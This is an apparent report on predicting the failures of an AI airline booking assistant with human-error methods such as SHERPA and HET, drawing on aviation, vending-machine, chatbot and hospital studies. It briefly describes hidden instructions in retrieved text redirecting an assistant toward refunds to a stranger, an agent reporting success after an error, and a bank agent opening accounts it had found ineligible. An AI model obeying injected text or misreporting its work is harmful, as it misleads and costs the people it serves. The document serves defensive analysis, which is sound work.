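At two minutes each, an analyst could work through 103 candidates in about three and a half hours. Working through all 5,253 possible pairs (103 × 102 / 2) at the same speed would take 175 hours.

Ten of the more important candidates are:

| Step | Error | Consequence | Recovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Identify the booking | I2: mishears a letter of the booking code | Finds no booking, or a stranger's | 2.2, if the names do not match | Let the traveller type the code |
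| 1.2 Learn the request | I2: takes "an earlier flight" to mean earlier that day, not an earlier date | Every later step serves the wrong goal | 5.1, if the traveller notices | Repeat the request with full dates before searching |
| 2.2 Look up the reservation | R2: opens another of the traveller's bookings | Applies the rules for the wrong fare | 5.1, if the traveller notices | Show the bookings and let the traveller pick |
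| 2.3 Find the rules | R3: finds the ban on changing basic economy flights, but not the permission to change cabin | Turns away a traveller it could help | 8.3, if staff know the rule | Retrieve all the rules for a fare together |
| 3.1 Check the cabin class | C1: omits the check | Makes a change the fare forbids | None | Make the tool refuse the change |
| 4.1 Search for fares | R2: reuses a fare from earlier in the conversation | Traveller agrees to an outdated price | 6.2, if the amount differs | Put a time on each fare and search again after ten minutes |
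| 4.4 Check flown flights | C1: omits the check | Outbound flight disappears from the booking | 7.1 | Have software carry flown flights over |
| 5.2 Get a yes | I2: treats "that sounds better" as consent | Charges for a change nobody agreed to | None | Require a button press beside the flights and price |
| 6.1 Submit the flights | A8: never submits them | Traveller arrives with the old ticket | 7.1 | Write the confirmation from the reservation record |
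| 8.2 Brief the staff | I3: leaves out the $100 limit | Staff arrange a change the traveller cannot afford | None, unless staff ask | Copy the conditions from 1.2 into a fixed form |

There is evidence for some of these failure points. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announces the latest version of the test, identifies authentication as the main bottleneck for voice agents, because once they mishear a name or email address, everything afterwards fails. SASY lists a task in which the mix-up at 2.2 is easy to make, because the customer holds both a basic economy and a business class reservation.

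The recovery column also shows which pairs of failures to examine. A failure does most harm when the step that should catch it fails too, so the analyst can pair each row with its recovery step and ignore most of the 5,253 pairs. For example, if the assistant never submits the change and also skips the final look at the reservation, the traveller learns at the airport that the booking wasn't changed. Catching either the misread request or the wrong booking depends on the traveller reading the offer at 5.1 carefully. An offer that states the booking code, route and full dates gives them a much better chance of noticing the error than "Shall I go ahead?"

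### Putting the remedy in the tool

Several of the remedies move a rule from the assistant's instructions into the surrounding software. This idea is older than SHERPA. Stanton and Baber's *Error by design* recounts how Chapanis investigated pilots in the 1940s who retracted the landing gear after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The designer had put two identical switches side by side. Chapanis proposed either separating the switches and making them look different, or disabling the gear switch once the aircraft had landed.

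Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested the equivalent of a disabled switch on the benchmark's airline tasks. Their software turns the written policy into rules and checks each tool call against them. Without the software, 234 of the 353 calls that changed a record (66.3%) broke the policy, compared with 3 of 116 (2.6%) with it. The number of calls that complied fell only slightly, from 119 to 113.

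The agent ran on a fairly small open-weight model, and a stronger one would probably break fewer rules. The 66.3% also depends on a strict reading of the consent rule. If one agreement can cover a batch of changes, the figure is 36.8%. Even so, the result is good evidence for putting the check at 3.1 into the tool.

Such a remedy can introduce new failures. When Yu and colleagues first had a language model extract the rules, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that the agent needed for authentication, so no conversation could have got past authentication. They added a step that finds and repairs such rules before the software enforces them. An analyst who recommends a new check should run it through the tree as well.

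### Where to stop splitting

Suppose the airline will accept an expected loss of £1 per conversation from any one step. The stop rule then gives different answers for two of the steps:

- Submitting the new flights (6.1) fails 2% of the time, and each failure costs £400 for a replacement ticket. The expected loss is 0.02 × £400 = £8, so the analyst should split the step further.
- Working out the price difference (4.5) fails once in 1,000 times, at a cost of £50. The expected loss is 0.001 × £50 = £0.05, so the analyst can stop.

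An analyst might split submitting the flights into four smaller steps: retrieve the flights the traveller agreed to, check the reservation code, send the change, and retrieve the tool's reply. These have 3 + 6 + 10 + 3 = 22 candidate failures, instead of the original 10. One is that the assistant does not read the reply, and so reports success after an error message. The analyst could easily miss this failure if submission were left as a single step.

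Published test results give some idea of the probabilities. *SENTINEL* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi-K3 passed 75.0% of its attempts at a set of the airline tasks. If each attempt consisted of the 19 steps outside the transfer to staff, and each step was equally and independently likely to fail, each step would fail about 1.5% of the time. This estimate is rough because the tasks include other jobs, such as cancellations, and some steps are surely harder than others.

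Not all the failures are the agent's fault. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems in their grading or specification. Annotators for *τ²-Bench* reviewed 100 airline conversations and found that the simulated customer had made the task impossible in 13.

Measuring the failure rate directly would take a lot of testing. The expected loss at step 6.1 falls below £1 only if the step fails less than once in 400 times. To be 95% confident of this, a tester would need to see about 1,200 submissions with no failures. Four runs of each of the 50 airline tasks give only 200 conversations, and not all of those involve a flight change.

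### Failures that the 24 modes do not prompt for

SHERPA's error modes describe departures from a correct step, so they are little help when nobody has decided what the correct step is. Cao found 15 gaps of this kind in the airline policy. For example, basic economy passengers may upgrade their cabin, and passengers in other cabins may change their flights, but the policy does not specify whether a basic economy passenger may upgrade and then change flights. Mia Li's request to cancel and rebook raises a similar question, since it would use two permitted actions to achieve what the rules forbid as a single action. Agents handle these gaps inconsistently. In four attempts at one task, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes treated the conditions for cancelling as limits on any cancellation and sometimes as limits on refunds alone.

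The latest version of the benchmark revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks but, as Cao points out, not the policy. In its answer key, the upgrade followed by a change is now allowed in one task and not allowed in another. In the retail domain, by contrast, the two gaps that Cao found caused no failures, because the tools block the disputed actions. The retail rules are also simpler, which may be part of the explanation.

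Cao's audit checks whether each clause covers the situation, handles edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and relies on unstated assumptions. An analyst could check each condition in a plan the same way, which would probably have exposed the missing branch for cancelling and rebooking.

An assistant may also apply a rule that is not in its policy. According to American Airlines' *Basic Economy*, customers can change or cancel within 24 hours of purchase if they booked at least two days before departure. The benchmark's ban on changes has no such exception. A model that learned about real airlines in training might therefore tell Mia Li that she can change her 21-hour-old ticket, even after retrieving the correct policy. An analyst could classify this error as "wrong information obtained", but that would draw attention to the look-up, which works in this case.

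An assistant can also carry out a check correctly and then ignore the result. Wang and colleagues found this in a simulated bank, where customers pushed for accounts they were not eligible for and the agent opened them anyway. A persistent traveller might cause the same failure at 3.1.

Hidden instructions are harder to fit into the scheme. A web page or message that the assistant retrieves may contain text meant to redirect it, and SHERPA's retrieval modes do not cover information that changes the assistant's goal. The damage may also appear several steps later, for example as a refund to a stranger's card at 6.2. Checking the payment itself can help, whatever the hidden text was. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues' software allowed payments only to people the user had named or paid before, and it blocked every attempt to pay the attacker's account.

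An analyst who knows about these failures can add modes for them, such as "applies a rule from outside the policy", "ignores the result of a check" and "follows an instruction in retrieved text". Trying these three on all 22 steps would add 66 candidates to the 103.

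## Controlled tests of error prediction, from vending machines to the flight deck

Human-factors researchers have asked analysts to predict the errors in a task, then compared the predictions with the errors users made. They wanted to measure how many real failures a list like the booking assistant's would catch and how many false alarms it would raise. The users were people pressing buttons and turning knobs, so the results apply to AI assistants only by analogy. Several of the experiments concern airliner cockpits, because aviation regulators wanted a way to find error-prone designs before they caused accidents.

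### Why aviation wanted the tests

By the 1990s the accident rate for airliners had stopped falling. Harris and colleagues put it at about one serious accident per million departures throughout the decade, and estimate that up to 75% of recent accidents had a major human-factors component. Automated cockpits had made flying safer overall, but pilots began to make new kinds of error in them. After accidents at Nagoya, Cali and Strasbourg, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a study of how pilots interact with modern cockpits.

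The study, published in 1996, found that pilots could lose track of what the autopilot was doing, that some display symbols were confusing, and that controls followed inconsistent conventions. It also criticised design teams for lacking human-factors expertise. One of its 51 recommendations was that the FAA should evaluate each new cockpit for design-induced errors before certifying the aircraft. Design-induced errors are mistakes that the equipment makes more likely, like the mix-up of identical switches that Chapanis investigated.

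A method for certifying aircraft must be simple enough for the regulator's test pilots to use without being human-factors specialists, and designers need to apply it early, while the cockpit is still easy to change. Its results must also be consistent, so that certification doesn't depend on which analyst does the assessment. The industry was sceptical of any method for calculating the probability of a pilot's error, and FAA guidance suggested that no such estimate could be reliable. Harris and colleagues therefore tested only whether analysts could identify the errors.

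### Scoring a list of predictions

Each candidate error can turn out in one of four ways. If the analyst predicted it, it is a hit when users really made the error and a false alarm when they did not. If the analyst did not predict it, it is a miss when users made the error and a correct rejection when they did not. The sensitivity index combines the four counts into a score from 0 to 1:

S = ½ [ hits / (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) ]

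The first fraction is the hit rate, the share of real errors that the analyst predicted. The second is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-errors wrongly predicted as errors. An analyst who flags every candidate has a rate of 1 on both, so the index is ½ (1 + 1 − 1) = 0.5. Flagging nothing also gives ½ (0 + 1 − 0) = 0.5, and tossing a coin for each candidate gives 0.5 on average. The index therefore deals with the objection that a long enough list would catch every error.

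The index is less good at showing how much work the false alarms will cause. When real errors are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits. Suppose that 10 of the booking assistant's 103 candidate failures really happen, and that an analyst flags 8 of those 10 along with 28 of the other 93. The index is ½ (0.80 + 1 − 0.30) = 0.75, which seems good, but 28 of the 36 predictions are wrong.

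The score also depends on how many implausible candidates the researcher includes. If the same analysis included another 100 of these, such as a "misaligned" database query, the analyst would correctly reject them all. The false-alarm rate would drop from 30% to 15% and the index would rise to 0.83, even though the predictions were the same. Scores from studies with different sets of candidates are therefore hard to compare. The index also doesn't account for severity, so forgetting the landing gear counts the same as misreading the flap position.

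### Eight engineers predict pilots' errors

Harris and colleagues trained eight graduate engineers in SHERPA. None was an expert in aviation or human factors, and they practised on tasks unrelated to flying. They then received a finished task tree for landing a modern airliner at New Orleans on autopilot, a demonstration on Microsoft's flight simulator, and photographs of the controls. They used these to predict the errors pilots could make, and repeated the exercise four weeks later.

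To find out what errors pilots actually made, the researchers sent a questionnaire to pilots of the same aircraft at three British airlines. Its 70 questions asked whether pilots had made particular errors themselves or knew someone who had. The 46 who replied reported 57 different errors. The most common was turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob, which 78.3% admitted to. Almost half (45.7%) had flown with the wrong air pressure set, and 19.6% had forgotten to lower the landing gear until someone reminded them.

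The analysts' average index was 0.68 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second. Pooling the predictions gave a far better result, with 52 hits, 5 misses and 4 false alarms. The table compares the pooled result with two of the individual ones.

| Predictions | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All analysts, pooled | 52 | 5 | 4 | 179 | 0.95 |
| Analyst 3, second attempt | 44 | 60 | 27 | 242 | 0.66 |
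| Analyst 4, second attempt | 98 | 6 | 116 | 153 | 0.76 |

The pooled result is hard to believe. Harris and colleagues write that one or more of the analysts predicted each of the 52 hits, which implies that the pool combines everybody's predictions. It should then also contain everybody's false alarms, which ranged from 27 to 116 per analyst. But the pool has only 56 predictions in total, fewer than the 67 made by the most cautious analyst.

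The pooled and individual figures are also based on different sets of possible errors. The pooled figures cover 57 errors that pilots reported and 183 that they did not, while nearly all the individual rows cover 104 and 269. The paper does not explain the difference. On the individual figures, a list combining all the second attempts would include at least Analyst 4's 116 false alarms, so even if it included every error that pilots reported, its index could be no higher than ½ (1 + 1 − 116/269) = 0.78. The researchers may have merged similar predictions or dropped those that few analysts shared, but without knowing the rule for combining the lists, nobody else could expect to repeat the result.

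The individual scores are a better guide to what a newly trained analyst can do. On the second attempt, the average analyst found about 65% of the errors, with 68 hits and 60 false alarms, so about half of the predictions were right. This is a useful result for engineers who had just learned the method. Harris and colleagues are more cautious, putting the individual score at about 0.6 and calling it "toward the lower end of being acceptable".

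An analyst can score well on the index despite many false alarms. Analyst 4 found all but six of the errors and had one of the best scores, but more than half of this analyst's 214 predictions were false alarms. Analyst 3 made only 71 predictions, 62% of them correct, and scored ten points lower. Harris and colleagues argue that extra false alarms are perfectly acceptable in a safety-critical industry if the hit rate rises too. That is reasonable for an airliner, which a manufacturer certifies once and sells for decades, but the developer of an assistant that changes every few months may be less willing to accept the extra false alarms.

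### How independent were the pilots' answers?

Ideally, the record of real errors would be independent of the predictions. But Harris and colleagues wrote the questionnaire partly from the same task tree that they gave to the analysts. If the tree omitted a step, the analysts were unlikely to predict an error there, and the pilots were less likely to be asked about it. Such an error would probably have been missing from the comparison, when it should have counted as a miss.

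To guard against this, the researchers added questions based on observation flights and interviews with pilots, and left space for respondents to describe other errors. But people answer specific questions more readily than they fill in blank space, so the true share of missed errors is probably higher than the published one.

The number of false alarms may be overstated, however. A prediction counted as false if none of the 46 pilots reported the error, but the error could still happen. If one pilot in 100 has made a certain error, there is a 63% chance (0.99⁴⁶) that nobody in a random group of 46 has made it. Asking pilots about their colleagues too makes a report more likely, but some rare errors must still have been missed. Those are often the errors a safety analyst most wants to find, and predicting one would have lowered the analyst's score.

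Developers of AI assistants can avoid much of this problem because they have traces of what their agents did, so they don't have to rely on what a pilot remembers or is willing to admit. They can also run the same task thousands of times to see whether a rare failure occurs. A similar study of an assistant could therefore be more rigorous than the original, provided that the people who label the failures in the traces have not seen the task tree.

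The experiment also tested only part of the method. The analysts received a complete tree of a normal landing, so the scores measure how well they applied the error modes, not how well they would have split up the task themselves. The trees that analysts build on their own may be much worse.

The analysts were moderately consistent between their two attempts. Harris and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.7 but do not specify which figures they correlated. They cannot have used the index scores, because the eight pairs in their results correlate at only about 0.3. One analyst went from 38 hits to 71 in four weeks, and the paper mentions no feedback in between. Correlations based on eight people are very imprecise, but a manufacturer would have reason to worry if its certificate depended on when the analyst assessed the cockpit.

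### A shorter list made for cockpits

The Human Error Template (HET), the list of 12 error modes written for cockpits, appears to do better than SHERPA on this kind of task. In *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)* (Stanton, Harris and colleagues, 2006), it predicted pilots' landing errors better than SHERPA, HEIST or the HAZOP guidewords. *Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009), by the same eight researchers, compares HET with three other methods for an approach and landing, and also reports that HET's predictions were the most accurate.

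Both papers come from the team that introduced HET, so a test by other researchers would carry more weight. HET may also have had an advantage on this task, because its developers drew the 12 error modes partly from a questionnaire about landing an Airbus A320 and then tested HET on an approach and landing. It may do less well on other tasks, such as taxiing or dealing with an engine fire.

The 2009 study also pooled predictions from several analysts using different methods. The pooled predictions were more accurate than those from three of the methods, but not more accurate than HET's. Stanton and colleagues still recommend using several methods and analysts together, although this result gives a team that already uses HET little reason to do the extra work.

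### Structured prediction against guesswork

None of the cockpit studies included people who worked without a method, so they cannot show whether using one helps. The closest thing to a comparison between HTA and ad hoc red teaming is a set of experiments on buying chocolate from a vending machine.

In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber asked three groups of 36 students to predict the errors people would make when buying a 24p Lion Bar with a 50p coin. All the students had used the machine and attended a two-hour lecture and video on human error. One group then simply wrote down the errors they expected. The other two received a task tree and another hour of training in either SHERPA or TAFEI, a method for finding unwanted transitions between a device's states. The researchers had watched 75 purchases without the customers' knowledge and seen nine kinds of error, such as pressing the wrong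 letter or leaving without the change.

Both structured groups predicted more of the nine errors than the unstructured group did. SHERPA produced more hits than TAFEI, but also more false alarms. Stanton and Baber's *Validating TAFEI* gives the detailed results for TAFEI and the unstructured group, and compares them with an earlier study by Stanton and Stevenage (1998) in which novices used SHERPA. The table shows all three sets of results.

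| Approach | Errors found, out of nine | False alarms | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 2.8 | 1.8 | about 0.64 |
| TAFEI, first attempt | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| SHERPA | about 6 | 15.4 | 0.73 to 0.76 |

Two of these entries are calculated from the published figures. The unstructured group's index assumes the same 69 non-errors as for TAFEI. The number of SHERPA hits assumes that the same nine errors were the target and that the hit rate was between 66% and 72%, which follows from the index and a false-alarm rate of about 20%. Stanton and Baber give hit rates of 25% and 39% for the first two groups because they divide by 11 errors. The hits and misses in their results add up to nine, which makes the rates 31% and 48%.

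Compared with guesswork, SHERPA roughly doubled the number of real errors that a novice found, but it also produced about 14 more false alarms. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If checking a false alarm takes ten minutes, the extra ones take well over two hours. That time is well spent if one of the three additional real errors would have sent refunds to strangers, but it may not be for a chocolate machine. Stanton and Baber worry that analysts who raise too many false alarms will lose their credibility.

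TAFEI raised about a tenth as many false alarms as SHERPA because it covers only the actions the machine allows the user to take next. The two methods still had almost the same index, because the vending machine offers so many non-errors that 14 more false alarms barely change it. A vending machine has few enough states for an analyst to draw on one page. A conversation with an assistant can follow almost any course, so TAFEI would be easier to apply to the booking system behind the assistant, where a reservation has only a few possible states.

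The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence for HTA. The structured groups had 50% more training than the unstructured group, and they were given a task tree that someone else had drawn. Part of their advantage may come from the extra hour of training or from having the steps written out, rather than from the error modes. Stanton and Baber argue that the structure helps by relieving the analyst's memory while leaving room for judgement. If so, a bare list of steps might give a tester much of the benefit with little effort, which would be easy to test on an assistant.

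The students in the unstructured group also differed from red teamers in that they wrote down errors they imagined, whereas a red teamer tries an input, sees what the assistant does, and uses the result to choose the next one. This feedback should make ad hoc probing more productive than imagining errors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a method helps people predict errors, but only weak evidence that it would outperform testers who can try inputs.

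### Practice, expertise and simply watching

The students who used TAFEI repeated the task twice more, at weekly intervals. Their average number of hits rose from 4.3 to 5.4 at the second attempt and stayed there at the third, while their index rose from 0.73 to 0.79. They were analysing the same machine and had seen the record of observed errors between sessions, so some of the improvement must have come from memory. Surprisingly, seeing the record did not help them more. One of the nine errors was pushing the machine's flap too early, which only one of the 36 students predicted at first and only 14 predicted at the third attempt.

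The students became more consistent with practice. Their index scores correlated at 0.46 between the first and second attempts, and at 0.67 between the second and third. For SHERPA, the corresponding correlations in the 1998 study ranged from 0.32 to 0.65.

Experts appear to do much better. Baber and Stanton compared expert predictions with errors at ticket machines on the London Underground, where observers recorded more than 300 purchases. The observers saw nine of the 12 types of error predicted by the SHERPA analysis and all ten predicted by the TAFEI analysis. However, the predictions came from only two analysts, both experts in the methods, so a typical developer may not do as well.

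Baber and Stanton also found that prediction took far less time than direct observation to reach a similar standard. But the observers had seen 90% of the error types within the first 20 purchases, and no new types appeared after 75. On a simple machine, then, watching a few dozen customers reveals nearly all the common errors.

Observing an AI assistant is even quicker, since a developer can simulate 20 conversations in minutes. For common failures, this removes most of the time that prediction saved over observation in the ticket hall. Prediction still has an advantage when a failure is too rare to appear in a small sample, or when the simulated customers never create the conditions for it. It can also begin before the developer has a working assistant to test.

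Huang and Strigini (2021), in *HEDP*, applied such early prediction to software, using knowledge of how people make mistakes to forecast the defects that programmers would introduce. With their method, analysts predicted 7 of 22 types of defect from the requirements alone. That hit rate is low compared with the roughly 65% that the engineers reached on the landing task, but the analysts had no device to look at, and a defect predicted this early takes very little effort to prevent.

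### Lists written for conversational agents

The experiments with pilots and vending machines used lists of human errors. *Heuristic Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Langevin, Lordon and colleagues, 2021) tested lists for finding faults in conversational agents. These lists contain heuristics, or rules of good design, and the evaluators worked without a task tree. The study is still relevant to choosing error modes because it compares a general list with one written for conversational agents.

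The general list was usability specialist Jakob Nielsen's ten heuristics, which include keeping the user informed of the system's status and preventing errors. Langevin and colleagues adapted these using 131 suggestions from the research literature and comments from nine experts. Their additions include preserving the context of a conversation and being trustworthy. Over three rounds, they then gave each list to a different group of evaluators and counted the problems each group found.

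| System | Evaluators per list | Found with agent list | Found with general list | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant for workplace messages | 6 | 30 | 23 | 42 |
| Chatbot for a hospital survey | 6 | 23 | 29 | 53 |
| Same chatbot, after revising the agent list | 4 | 35 | 28 | 63 |

The agent list did better than the general list in the first and third rounds and worse in the second. The way the researchers chose evaluators may partly explain the first two results. They removed people with a lot of experience, then kept the six in each group who had found the most problems. In the first round, they had eight people to choose from in the agent-list group but only six in the general-list group. In the second, they had six in the agent-list group and nine in the general-list group. Both times, they could drop the weakest evaluators only from the group whose list did better.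 When they later counted the problems found by everyone who had tested the chatbot in the second round, the totals were almost equal, at 33 for the agent list and 34 for the general list.

The third round is more convincing because it used all eight of its evaluators, who were freelance professionals. Four people using the revised agent list found 35 problems, compared with 22 for the best four users of the original version. With the general list, which had not changed, the number rose only from 24 to 28, so the new evaluators alone probably do not explain the improvement. But the evaluators with the agent list rated their own experience with this kind of evaluation higher than those with the general list did (3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75).

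A bigger problem is that Langevin and colleagues had revised their list based on the problems it missed on this same chatbot. For example, after evaluators using the general list noticed text overflowing from its box, the researchers made visual design more prominent in their own list. Some improvement on that chatbot was almost inevitable. A third system that the researchers had not seen before would have been a fairer test.

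The count of "known problems" is not independent either, because it consists of the problems the evaluators found plus some the researchers added. A fault that everybody overlooked therefore does not count as a miss. Stanton and Baber criticise the same practice in other usability research. When writers claim that a handful of evaluators can find 80% of the problems, they often mean 80% of those the same technique found. Langevin and colleagues also removed mistaken entries before counting, so there is no false-alarm rate and no way to calculate a sensitivity index.

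The additional problems were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, the problems that evaluators found only with the agent list in the third round averaged 1.8, compared with 2.1 for those they found only with the general list. Evaluators found 24 problems rated above 2 with the agent list and 21 with the general list, including 18 found with both, so the agent list was slightly better for finding serious problems.

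These results modestly support adding error modes such as "follows an instruction in retrieved text" to SHERPA before using it on an assistant. They also suggest a way to check whether the additions help. A developer could write the new modes while studying a booking assistant's failures, then have analysts predict a different assistant's errors with and without those modes, and compare both sets of predictions with that assistant's traces.

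## Case studies in anaesthesia and intensive care

Anaesthetists and intensive-care staff gather information from several sources, choose between options, act through equipment and pass the patient on to colleagues. This is closer to an assistant's work than landing an airliner on autopilot or buying a chocolate bar, which both follow a fairly fixed course. Several research teams have applied HTA to this work in real hospitals. Unlike the cockpit researchers, they did not score their predictions against a record of actual errors, so their studies mainly show what the method produces on a long and complicated task.

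### Anaesthesia from planning to waking

*Human factors in anaesthetic practice* (Phipps, Meakin and colleagues, 2008) used HTA to set out the steps in preparing and delivering an anaesthetic, then SHERPA to look for possible errors at each step. The analysis covered planning before the operation, checking the anaesthetic machine, induction (putting the patient to sleep), maintenance (keeping the patient asleep during surgery) and emergence (when the patient wakes). The tasks in the induction room were the most demanding.

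Phipps and colleagues recommended support with handling information and making decisions for the planning and maintenance phases. For machine checks, induction and emergence, they recommended simplifying or automating steps, or changing the physical workspace. These recommendations fit the work. During maintenance, an anaesthetist watches monitors and judges whether a change matters, so a misread signal is a more likely problem than a clumsy movement, whereas induction involves many physical actions in a short time.

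The booking assistant's tree divides in a similar way. Better retrieval would help it find the right fare rule, while a simpler tool would help it submit the change. A developer who added prompt instructions to fix both kinds of failure would be treating them as the same problem.

Later work supports changing the workspace. In *Safer anaesthetic rooms*, Davis, Hignett and colleagues (2016) combined HTA with body measurements and link analysis, which maps movements between people and equipment. They found several design faults that made it harder to prepare drugs and patients, and recommended changes to the rooms' layout. They caution that the details may not apply to other hospitals.

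### Decisions that a list of actions hides

Much of an anaesthetist's skill lies in noticing and deciding, which a task tree records poorly. Caird-Daley, Fletcher and Baker (2013) explain in *Automating Human Skills* that the bottom level of a typical tree lists observable actions, and decisions appear only in the plans. A plan might include giving a drug if the patient's blood pressure falls, but it would not show how the anaesthetist notices the fall or decides that the reading is real and the cuff hasn't slipped.

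Phipps, Meakin and Beatty (2011) tried to fill this gap by adding a framework that the engineer Jens Rasmussen published in 1983. It divides performance into three levels, each needing more mental effort than the one before:

- Skill-based: routine, practised actions, such as holding a mask over the patient's face.
- Rule-based: applying a known rule to a problem, such as treating low blood pressure according to a protocol.
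- Knowledge-based: reasoning about a problem with no obvious answer, such as why a patient's oxygen level keeps falling after the usual remedies.

The level affects the choice of remedy. A reminder may be enough for an anaesthetist who skips a check through inattention, but it will not help one who is following the rule for a different machine and so believes the check is unnecessary. SHERPA records both errors as "check omitted". For the booking assistant, the knowledge-based level would include requests that the policy does not clearly cover, such as Mia Li's wish to cancel and rebook.

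Phipps, Meakin and Beatty also wanted to identify requirements for the design of information, which is the purpose of the Sub-Goal Template.

Caird-Daley and colleagues used Rasmussen's levels to analyse welding, and their analysis shows how much a tree can leave out. One step in their tree was to control the torch's movement. They watched and questioned two experienced welders and found that this step served three purposes, each with its own cue. The welder looks at the angle of the molten metal, uses the filler rod to feel how sticky the metal is, and listens for a faint hiss that means the electrode is too high. The researchers often found it hard to separate skill-based from rule-based performance. They also had trouble describing the most practised skills, because welders use them without conscious thought.

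Tasks that change while someone is doing them are still difficult to analyse. In *Perceptual control and feedback control in the analysis of complex tasks*, Phipps and Harris propose basing task analysis on perceptual control theory, which holds that people act to keep what they perceive close to a desired state. The carpenter in Annett's example works this way.

### A tracheostomy in 395 steps

The analysis by Lavelle and colleagues, from St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, shows how large a clinical task tree can become. In the procedure they studied, one doctor looks after the patient's existing breathing tube, another guides a camera down the airway, and a third inserts a new tube through the neck. The researchers reviewed four documents, filmed the procedure on four patients and drafted a separate tree for each role. The seven doctors they had filmed corrected the drafts, and the researchers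 merged the three trees.

The table shows some of the results by phase.

| Phase | Steps | Communication steps | Errors that could threaten life | High-risk steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and documentation checks | 44 | 3 | 28 | 6 |
| Preparation | 221 | 3 | 80 | 39 |
| Tracheostomy | 103 | 15 | 49 | 26 |
| Follow-up care | 27 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 395 | 24 | 166 | 72 |

Two-thirds of the steps come before the tracheostomy itself, but most of the communication happens during it, when three people have to coordinate their movements in one airway. The tree also includes conditions that a simple checklist might omit. After inserting the new tube, the team normally confirms its position with the camera and then connects the ventilator. If the patient's oxygen saturation is below 90%, they connect the ventilator first.

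The risk ratings are less reliable than the tree. Apart from the 72 high-risk steps, Lavelle and colleagues rated 246 as medium risk and 72 as low, and judged error impossible at the other five. They defined high risk as a score of 6 or 7, but the score is severity (1 to 3) multiplied by probability (1 to 4), so it can reach 12. They apparently counted higher scores as high risk too. For example, they describe an incomplete handover to the bedside nurse, which must score at least 8, as both very likely and high-risk.

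The published counts of high-risk steps do not match the severity and probability scores. In follow-up care, nine errors have the highest severity score, but only six errors in the whole phase have the lowest probability score. At least three of the nine must therefore score 6 or more, yet the published count of high-risk steps is one. The counts for the safety checks and the tracheostomy are also too low, by at least one and three respectively. The true shortfall could be much larger, since about 156 steps would score 6 or more if severity and probability were unrelated. Anyone using these ratings to decide which steps to fix first should recalculate them.

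The researchers could also have tested their probability scores against their recordings. They put the probability of 52 errors at more than 1 in 50, 133 at more than 1 in 100 and 102 at more than 1 in 1,000. These minimum rates add up to about 2.5 errors per procedure, or ten in the four procedures they filmed. They do not report how many errors the recordings show.

The suggested remedies are much vaguer than the steps. The most common were checklists and audits, mandatory training, practice in simulation, a consultant's involvement in every procedure, and a hospital culture that puts safety first. A trainee can easily act on "look for an allergy wristband", but it is harder to know how a hospital should improve its culture. The researchers put the tree to immediate use by following it to perform the procedure on a manikin, which they filmed for trainees. They call the analysis a "first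 draft" because it relies on a few experts from one hospital.

### Handing a patient over to the ward

Patients who recover in intensive care usually move to an ordinary ward, where different staff take over. *Medication safety for intensive care patients transferring to a hospital ward* (Bourne, Phipps and colleagues, 2022) used HTA to identify the steps in this move, the possible errors and the priorities for making medication safer. Intensive-care staff change a patient's drugs many times, so ward staff need to know which changes to keep. They may mistakenly continue a drug that the patient needed only while critically ill, or fail to restart a long-term drug that was paused in intensive care.

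*Improving medication safety for intensive care patients transitioning to a hospital ward* (Bourne, Jeffries and colleagues, 2024) reports on focus groups in which staff and members of the public described how the second mistake happens. An intensive-care team may stop a patient's blood-pressure drugs because they are temporarily unsafe. When the patient arrives on the ward without them, the junior doctors assume there was an important reason for stopping them. One participant summed up their thinking as "who am I to question ITU [intensive care]?" Sometimes nobody reviews the decision until the patient's blood pressure sets off an alert. In other cases a doctor notices the gap only when the patient is about to go home, and prescribes all the drugs again at the maximum dose.

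The list of drugs that reaches the ward in this example is accurate, but it lacks the reason for the missing drugs and the conditions for restarting them. An analyst could record this as SHERPA's "communication incomplete", but only if they thought to ask why something was absent. The same problem could arise between two AI agents. If a booking arrives without a checked bag, the second agent cannot tell whether the traveller declined one or the first agent failed to ask. A handoff form could include a field for things left out on purpose.

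A complete message may still fail if it reaches the wrong person or arrives at the wrong time. *Understanding medication safety involving patient transfer from intensive care to hospital ward* (Bourne, Jeffries and Phipps, 2023) looks for more causes like these through interviews with staff on both sides of the handoff. One participant described giving complex information to a ward nurse at eight in the evening, and pointed out that the nurse's priorities would be completely different by the end of the night shift. Others complained that intensive care and the wards use different computer systems, and that the staff who receive a patient at night may not be the ones who follow up the next day.

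This research has gone further than most towards changing practice. Bourne and colleagues used the task analysis and their other studies to design a package of seven measures, including a targeted medication review and a documented medication plan. In 2024 they wrote that hospitals still needed to test whether the package was workable before anyone could evaluate its effects. Simpler programmes of staff education and guidelines had already reduced the number of patients who left hospital on drugs they no longer needed, but these programmes were not designed to prevent failures to restart long-term drugs, which clinicians see as the greater risk.

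### Work as imagined and work as done

Human-factors researchers distinguish work as imagined, which is what people should do according to the rules, from work as done, which is what they actually do when time is short or the rules conflict. An analyst who builds a task tree from written procedures will describe work as imagined.

Dominic Furniss, a human-factors consultant, describes a study of how automation might fit into intensive care in Human Reliability Associates' *AI Agents and Human Performance*. He learned that nurses sometimes broke hospital rules by giving drugs before a prescription existed, when a patient needed a drug urgently and no doctor was available. Experienced nurses judged that waiting could be more dangerous than breaking the rule, especially if the drug was fairly mild or the patient was already receiving it.

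A tree drawn from the rules would put "obtain the prescription" before "give the drug" and include no other route. An analyst applying SHERPA to this tree would probably classify giving the drug first as an error. The obvious remedy would be a pump that will not run without a prescription. *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration* (Furniss, Nelson and colleagues, 2020), apparently from the same project, warns that such a system could be disastrous in an emergency. The suggestion that a booking tool should block forbidden flight changes is similar but much safer, because a traveller can usually wait for a member of staff.

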